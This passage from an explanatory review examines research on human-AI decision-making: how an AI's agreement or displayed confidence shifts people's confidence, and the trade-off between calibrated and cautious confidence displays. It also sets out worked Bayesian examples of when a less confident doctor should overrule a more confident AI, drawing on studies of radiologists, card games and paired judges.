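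A perfectly rational person could also become more confident after switching. Suppose she gives her own diagnosis a 60% chance of being right and two alternatives 20% each. She believes that the AI is right 80% of the time and that its mistakes are unrelated to hers and split evenly between the wrong diagnoses. If the AI agrees with her, her confidence should rise to 92%. If it disagrees, her confidence in her own diagnosis should fall to 25% and her confidence in the AI's should rise to 67%. She should then switch, and be slightly more confident in the AI's diagnosis than she was in her own at the start.

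The researchers found a similar difference between agreement and contradiction among people who kept their diagnosis. However, the people most shaken by a contradiction had probably switched diagnoses, leaving those it had affected least. Asking everyone for a probability for each of the three diagnoses, before and after the advice, would show how much the contradiction lowered their confidence in their first choice.

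The extra confidence after agreement had no basis in this experiment, because the AI would have agreed with any diagnosis, though participants couldn't know that. A real AI's agreement is usually some evidence that a diagnosis is right, but it can do harm when the person and the AI make the same mistake. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an AI repeated pathologists' wrong estimates of how much of a sample was tumour, which reinforced the errors.

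Frequent agreement could also explain part of what Li and colleagues found. Their AI advisor agreed with participants' first answers in about 69% of decisions. If each agreement raises confidence and each contradiction barely lowers it, people will become more sure of themselves across 40 profiles even if they ignore the 80% figure.

Other experiments differ on whether AI help makes people more confident in their decisions. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people classifying news became more confident after seeing an AI's answers and explanations (5.29 to 5.75 out of 7), whether or not the AI's label matched the reference label. Their own answers matched the reference label only about half the time, both before and after. In the Raven puzzle study, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the AI's answer improved students' accuracy but not their confidence,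 and adding explanations made them more confident without improving accuracy further. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), AI support did not significantly change people's confidence in parole decisions.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high (about 5.9 out of 7) than when it was low (about 5.6). This is sensible if the AI is right more often when it is more certain.

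### Handing over memory or judgement

People can leave part of their mental work to a system, which psychologists call cognitive offloading. In *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, Cheatle and Banks (2026) gave people diagnostic tasks with different amounts of help remembering and judging information. Confidence matched accuracy most closely among people who had no help. Those who handed over only the judgement became overconfident, while those who handed over both memory and judgement became underconfident.

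People may have become underconfident without feeling less sure, because the system's help may have raised their accuracy while their confidence stayed the same. A designer would need to know whether confidence fell or accuracy rose, because reassuring people whose accuracy rose with the system's help makes sense only if they will still have that help the next time they decide.

In the law test with ChatGPT, by contrast, people overestimated their scores by about as much without AI as with it. The timing of help may matter. *Harder Than You Think*, which covers eight experiments with 2,440 people, reports that people were better calibrated when help came after a delay or when they had to actively choose it. Immediate help may be easier to mistake for one's own knowledge.

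### Confidence that informs and confidence that teaches

The blood-cell experiment reveals a conflict for designers. To be accurate, the display for an AI that is right 94% of the time should usually show very high confidence. But a person who is right about 70% of the time needs to learn to be much less certain, and a display that showed the level of doubt she should have would understate the AI's accuracy.

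Understating an AI's confidence can lead to bad decisions while people are using it. Suppose an AI displays 70% confidence on cases it gets right 90% of the time, and a calibrated user is 75% sure of a different answer. If she chooses the answer with the higher stated confidence, she keeps her own. If there are only two possible answers and her errors are independent of the AI's, the AI would be right in 75% of such disagreements. Hegeman and colleagues also point to earlier evidence that exaggerating an AI's confidence can make decisions more accurate, because people trust it more. The display that leads to the best decisions with the AI may therefore be the opposite of the one that best prepares people to work without it.

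Another possible aim is to align an AI's confidence with people's confidence in their own predictions. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that when the two are perfectly aligned, people can more efficiently learn the best way to combine them. This result applies to learning to decide with an AI, whereas the blood-cell participants had to learn to judge without one.

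A designer could use a cautious confidence display for practice and a calibrated one for real decisions. But if people's confidence drifts towards the confidence an AI displays, months of work with a highly confident AI could undo the practice. Li and colleagues suggest giving overconfident users an AI that expresses less confidence. This would have to be tailored to each person, because the same display could make an underconfident user even less confident. Feedback on people's own accuracy is safer where the right answers are available, because it weakened the drift without misrepresenting the AI.

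A cautious display also raises a question of honesty. Hegeman and colleagues argue that the calibrated probability should remain available and that designers should be open about any version they have altered for teaching. People might still learn from the display if they knew it had been altered. Participants in the study knew that the AI was about 94% accurate, and those who saw its cautious probabilities still learned from them. But nobody told them that the probabilities were too low, and a display with that label hasn't been tested yet.

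## When a less confident person should overrule the AI

Suppose a doctor is 60% sure that a patient has an infection (answer A), while an AI is 80% confident that he doesn't (answer B). The confidence gap favours the AI by 20 points. The doctor should follow the AI if five conditions hold:

1. There are only two possible answers.
2. Both were equally likely before anyone examined the case.
3. The two possible mistakes are equally costly.
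4. The doctor and the AI both have calibrated confidence.
5. Their evidence is independent, meaning that for patients with the same true condition, knowing the doctor's opinion doesn't help predict the AI's.

Bayes' rule then combines the two opinions by multiplying their odds. The doctor gives infection a 60% chance, so the doctor's odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The AI gives it a 20% chance, so its odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.

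odds of A = 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375

probability of A = 0.375 / 1.375 = 27%

More generally, if the doctor gives A a probability of p and the AI gives B a probability of q, then

odds of A = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [q / (1 − q)]

The odds are above 1 only when p is greater than q, so under these conditions the more confident party is the better bet.

### Breaking the conditions one at a time

Each row below changes one thing about the example. The doctor still says 60% and the AI still shows 80%.

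| What changes | Probability of A | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% | B |
| The doctor is right 85% of the time when she says 60% | 59% | A |
| The AI is right 55% of the time when it shows 80% | 55% | A |
| Only 10% of such patients have an infection | 77% | A |
| Missing an infection costs five times as much as a false alarm | 27% | A |
| The doctor's 60% already reflects everything the AI used | 60% | A |

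If the doctor is right 85% of the time when she says 60%, her odds should be 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7. She sounds less sure than the AI but has the better record, so multiplying her odds by the AI's odds of 0.25 gives 1.4 in favour of infection.

The effect of rare conditions is less obvious. If 10% of such patients have an infection, a calibrated AI that gives this patient a 20% chance has found evidence for infection, even though its answer is "no infection". Both opinions already include the low starting rate, so multiplying them counts it twice. Dividing once by the starting odds (1 to 9) corrects this:

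odds of A = 1.5 × 0.25 ÷ (1/9) = 3.4

The harm from each kind of error should affect what the doctor does, but not how likely she thinks an infection is. If missing an infection is five times as harmful as a false alarm, she should treat whenever 5 × P(A) is greater than 1 − P(A), where P(A) is the probability of infection. This means treating whenever P(A) is above about 17%. At 27%, she should treat even though she accepts that the AI is probably right.

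When there are three possible answers, the best may be one that neither party chose. Suppose a doctor gives diagnoses A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5%, and an AI gives them 5%, 40% and 55%. The doctor picks A and the AI picks C. If all three diagnoses were equally likely at the start and the doctor's and AI's evidence is independent, B has a 77% chance of being right.

### What the AI doesn't know

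Suppose a doctor is 60% confident in her diagnosis and an AI is 80% confident in a different one. If she has noticed everything in the X-ray that the AI has, and also knows the patient's history, she should keep her diagnosis, because the AI's confidence is based on only part of what she knows. This is the clearest case for a less confident person to overrule an AI, but it is hard for the doctor to be sure it applies, because the AI may have noticed something in the X-ray that she missed.

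A less confident person who knows a fact the AI doesn't can start from the AI's probability and ask how much that fact should change it. To overturn an AI that is 80% confident, the fact must be more than four times as likely if she is right as if the AI is right. Suppose she suspects an infection that the AI considers only 20% likely. A cough that is twice as common in patients with the infection as in those without it would raise the probability of infection to 33%, which isn't enough to overrule the AI.

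Shared mistakes make a disagreement between two equally accurate parties less informative, but they don't change which one is more likely to be right. In a standard model where the two parties' evidence is normally distributed with a correlation of 0.4, the chance of infection in the opening example rises from 27% to 33%. Correlation matters far more when one party is much more accurate than the other.

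The AI's displayed confidence may also be wrong for cases unlike its training data. Steyvers and Kumar list poor performance on such cases among the problems that have drawn public scrutiny to AI systems. In the noisy-image experiments, the classifier with no training on distorted pictures had the worst-calibrated confidence of the three. A person may notice that a case is unusual when the AI's confidence doesn't reflect this, but unusual cases can be harder for people too. If the doctor and the AI are both right only 55% of the time on such patients, her doubts about the AI are no reason to prefer her own answer.

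### Choosing the more confident of two people

Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, tested the simple rule on pairs of people who never met. In one experiment, 38 people judged which of two brief displays contained an odd item and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Koriat matched them by accuracy into 19 pairs and took the more confident member's answer on each trial. Before comparing the ratings, he adjusted them so that people who were always confident didn't dominate, though the unadjusted ratings gave the same pattern.

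He then used lines and shapes that people had to compare by length or area, and deliberately included many that most people got wrong.

| Right answers | More accurate member | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd item | 67.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% |
| Lines, most people right | 81.6% | 85.0% | 77.1% |
| Lines, most people wrong | 25.0% | 17.1% | 34.2% |
| Shapes, most people right | 83.3% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
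| Shapes, most people wrong | 28.1% | 22.5% | 29.7% |

On the odd-item task, the more confident answers were modestly more accurate than those of even the more accurate member of the pair. For example, if the members of a pair disagreed on 40% of trials, the more confident one was right in only about 56% of those disagreements.

On questions most people got wrong, the rule made things worse, and choosing the less confident answer would have been better. Koriat's explanation is that people draw on a shared stock of clues and feel confident when the clues they think of point the same way, so confidence follows how popular an answer is. For example, someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia is likely to feel surer than someone who correctly says Canberra.

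Discussion doesn't necessarily help. In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015), 40 pairs of students compared lines, first separately and then together. Talking improved their answers on items most people got right. On items most people got wrong, it made their answers worse and made them more confident in their mistakes. A second experiment with geography questions gave very similar results.

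These tasks gave people little chance to prove an answer. Koriat describes work by Trouche and colleagues in which people solving reasoning problems often adopted the right answer after hearing a good argument for it, no matter how confident they had been. A person who can demonstrate that an AI's answer is wrong doesn't need to compare confidence levels.

Someone facing a single question usually can't tell whether it fools most people. Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist then at the University of Basel, asked in The Psychologist whether any cues could identify such questions in advance. Without such cues, Koriat thinks choosing the more confident answer still generally helps. An AI that learned from people's answers might share their common mistakes, and its high confidence would then be no protection against them.

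Differences in ability also matter. In the experiment that Koriat built on, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010, *Optimally interacting minds*) had pairs discuss their disagreements. Two people with nearly equal visual ability did better together than alone, but when their abilities were very different, the pair did worse than its better member would have done alone.

### Letting a statistical model weigh both confidences

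A statistical model can learn how much weight to give a person's confidence and an AI's. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) presents one built using about 29,000 answers from 145 people and the output of five image classifiers on a noisy-image task like the one described earlier.

The model learns from photographs with known answers. It estimates how accurate the person and the classifier are, what "low", "medium" and "high" confidence mean in practice, and how often both have difficulty with the same photograph. It then calculates the most probable answer for each new photograph, even if neither the person nor the classifier is calibrated.

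The researchers also tried leaving out one or both kinds of confidence:

| Confidence used by the model | Accuracy, least distorted | Accuracy, most distorted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.1% | 67.4% |
| Person's only | 91.1% | 70.1% |
| AI's only | 92.8% | 73.8% |
| Both | 93.3% | 74.8% |

Accuracy rose by at most one percentage point when people's confidence was added to the AI's. The AI's confidence helped more, probably because it covered all 16 categories while people gave a single rating on a three-level scale. A finer scale for people might have narrowed the difference.

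The evidence behind a person's answer correlated at about 0.4 with the evidence behind a classifier's, compared with about 0.7 between two people. This makes an AI a more useful second opinion than another person of the same accuracy. In some comparisons, a person did better paired with a less accurate classifier than with another person. However, a person and an AI outperformed both pairs of people and pairs of AIs only when the person and the AI were fairly similar in accuracy. In theory, there would still be some limit on how much their accuracies could differ even if their errors were completely unrelated.

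*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* extends the method beyond pictures, using it to combine the judgments of people and language models. But someone making the final decision herself has to weigh her judgment against the AI's in her head, without data on how their errors overlap.

### When calibration isn't enough

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that calibrated confidence can fail to support any sensible rule, meaning one where greater confidence never counts against an answer. Under such a rule, a doctor who would treat a patient when she and the AI both give a 70% chance of disease would also treat when both give 80%.

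In a small example based on their proof, a doctor and an AI each estimate the chance of disease in 600 patients, who fall into six groups of 100. The table shows how many patients in each group have the disease.

| | AI says 40% | AI says 50% | AI says 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor says 20% | 20 | – | – |
| Doctor says 50% | 20 | 80 | – |
| Doctor says 60% | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The AI and the doctor are both perfectly calibrated. For example, the AI estimates a 40% chance of disease for 300 patients, and 120 of them have it. The doctor estimates a 60% chance for 300 patients, and 180 of them have it.

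The best rule is correct for 80% of the patients, but it requires the doctor, when her own estimate is 60%, to diagnose disease if the AI's estimate is 40% and rule it out if the AI's estimate is 50%. A sensible rule would not rule out disease because the AI's estimate was higher. The best sensible rule diagnoses disease in both groups and is correct for 70% of all the patients. Calibration describes the average record of the doctor and of the AI separately, so it doesn't guarantee that their estimates make sense in combination.

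The missing condition is human alignment. It requires that if both the doctor and the AI give one group of patients at least as high a chance of disease as another, the disease is at least as common in the first group. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that under perfect alignment, some sensible rule is the best rule. They measure departures from alignment by the largest violation, which is 60 percentage points in the example (80% against 20%).

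A system can fix the problem by first asking how confident the person is, then calibrating the AI separately for each level of confidence. When the doctor says 60%, the AI would show 80%, 20% and 80% for the three groups in the bottom row. She could then follow the adjusted figure and be right 80% of the time. But that figure already includes her opinion, so weighing it against her own confidence would count her opinion twice.

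The researchers looked for misalignment in the data that Vodrahalli and colleagues had collected on paintings, cities, sarcasm and incomes. Alignment was best for cities, the only task where people's final estimates separated the two possible answers better than the AI's did. It was worst for incomes, where the largest violation was about 30 points. The researchers advise caution. The four tasks differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish that alignment caused the better final estimates for cities.

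### A card game and a theorem about learning

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) then ran an experiment with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red or black. They stated their confidence, saw a calibrated AI's estimate and could then change their guess.

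The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which cards people saw. In the poorly aligned group, people tended to see too few red cards when the pile held more reds than the AI's estimate implied, and too many when it held fewer. The largest violation of alignment was 20 points in this group, 6 points in a group that saw unbiased samples, and 10 points in a third group.

When their first guess was not the best one, people in the two better-aligned groups ended with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. The groups had also seen different evidence, so this result is weaker support for the theory than it seems. The limit described by the theorem can't account for most of the difference, because an analysis in the paper's appendix found that the accuracy of the best sensible rule barely differed between the groups.

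A fourth group allows a cleaner comparison because it saw cards biased in the same way as the poorly aligned group, but the researchers had adjusted the AI's estimates using data from 302 other people. This reduced the largest violation from 20 to 12 points. People chose the best guess about 2 percentage points more often, though the evidence for this improvement was weak in cases where their first guess had been wrong. The researchers expect more calibration data to produce a larger gain.

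Alignment may matter more for how quickly people can learn when to trust the AI. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* measures this by regret, the total loss from not having used the best rule from the start. With H levels of self-confidence, B levels of AI confidence and T decisions, the theorems give these growth rates:

regret without alignment, in the hardest cases: at least of order √(H × B × T)

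regret with perfect alignment: at most of order √(H × T × log T)

Without alignment, a learner may have to work out the best choice for each of the 52 combinations of her four confidence levels and the AI's 13. Under perfect alignment, she needs to learn only four cutoffs, one for each level of her own confidence. When she feels "low" confidence that a card is red, for example, the cutoff is the lowest AI estimate at which she should guess red.

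The researchers tested this by running learning algorithms on data from the card game and from Vodrahalli's experiments. Algorithms that looked for cutoffs had lower regret than one that treated each combination separately, except on the income task. Only algorithms did the learning, not people, and they were given the right answer after every decision, whereas a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether it would have been repaid.

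### Radiologists with information the AI lacked

Clinical history gives experts a plausible reason to overrule an AI that has seen only an image. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (August 2026 version, first released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested whether 227 professional radiologists could use clinical history alongside AI predictions.

In different parts of the experiment, the radiologists saw a chest X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had learned from 224,316 X-rays and used no other information. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy and saw its output for 50 example patients.

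The clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses. The AI's predictions didn't on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists and they moved their estimates towards its predictions. AI help improved their diagnoses when the AI was very confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. It also improved the diagnoses of radiologists who were unsure and worsened those of radiologists who were confident.

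To find out why, the researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with those of someone who combined the evidence correctly:

log-odds with AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds without AI)

For someone who combines the evidence correctly, b and d are both 1, and the AI's evidence includes only what is new to her. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgment, and they treated the two as independent although both were based on the same X-ray.

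Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and estimates a 70% chance of disease, and the AI also gives 70%, based on exactly the same shadow. Her estimate should stay at 70%, but it rises to 84% if she treats the AI's estimate as independent. Agarwal and colleagues show that radiologists would still do better with the AI's help if their only mistake were giving it too little weight, but counting the same evidence twice can make that help harmful.

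The experiment therefore supports only half of the case for overruling the AI, because radiologists have useful information that the AI lacks but don't combine it properly with the AI's predictions. The researchers estimate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more patients would be better off with a radiologist who sees the prediction.

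The researchers judged diagnoses against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists who saw the X-ray and the history. This standard can't reveal mistakes that specialists tend to share, and it may favour radiologists over an AI that reads images differently. The researchers report similar results with several other standards.

Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment supports the same conclusion. Once the AI had decided the cases where it was confident, people judged the rest about as accurately without its estimate as with it. The researchers say the radiologists gave the AI too little weight because they underrated it, whereas the fact-checkers overrated their own information.

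### Deciding whether to overrule

A person who disagrees with a more confident AI can ask herself several questions before keeping her answer:

- Can I show that the AI's answer is wrong, for example by checking a calculation or finding the original document?
- Do I know a specific fact that the AI didn't have, and how much more likely is that fact if I am right?
- Is this case different from those on which someone tested the AI?
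- When I overruled the AI in similar cases, how often was I right?
- Would one mistake be much worse than the other?

A less confident person's strong feeling of being right is not a separate reason to overrule the AI, because it is already part of her self-confidence. Her record in past disagreements with the AI is more useful than her overall accuracy, which includes easy cases where they agreed. But that record takes time to build, and someone who was right in six of ten disagreements may only have been lucky.

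These tests become harder to pass when the AI is much more accurate than the person. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the person and the AI make errors independently. If both are right 75% of the time, each is right in half of their disagreements. If the person is right 65% of the time and the AI 95%, the person is right in only 9% of their disagreements.

A person needs to be even more confident to overrule the AI when the two share errors. In the same model of correlated evidence, suppose a person is right 75% of the time and an AI 90% of the time, and both are calibrated. With independent evidence, she needs to be more than 80% sure to overrule an AI showing 80% confidence. With a correlation of 0.4, roughly what Steyvers and colleagues found, she would need to be about 99% sure. If she were right less than about 70% of the time, no level of confidence would be enough,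 and she would do best to copy the AI, as would most participants in the age-guessing experiment.

New facts also have to be stronger when a calibrated AI is more confident:

| AI confidence | How many times likelier the new fact must be if the person is right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

Few symptoms are 19 times as common in people with a disease as in people without it, but some facts easily pass the test. A doctor who discovers that the AI analysed another patient's X-ray should disregard its 99% confidence, no matter how unsure she is of her own diagnosis.

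Acting against a much better AI can also be justified when one kind of error does more harm than the other. Suppose the doctor suspects an infection but has only a 9% chance of being right. If missing an infection is five times as harmful as a false alarm, she shouldn't treat it, because the threshold for treatment is 17%. If missing one is 20 times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 5%, and she should treat the patient or order another test.
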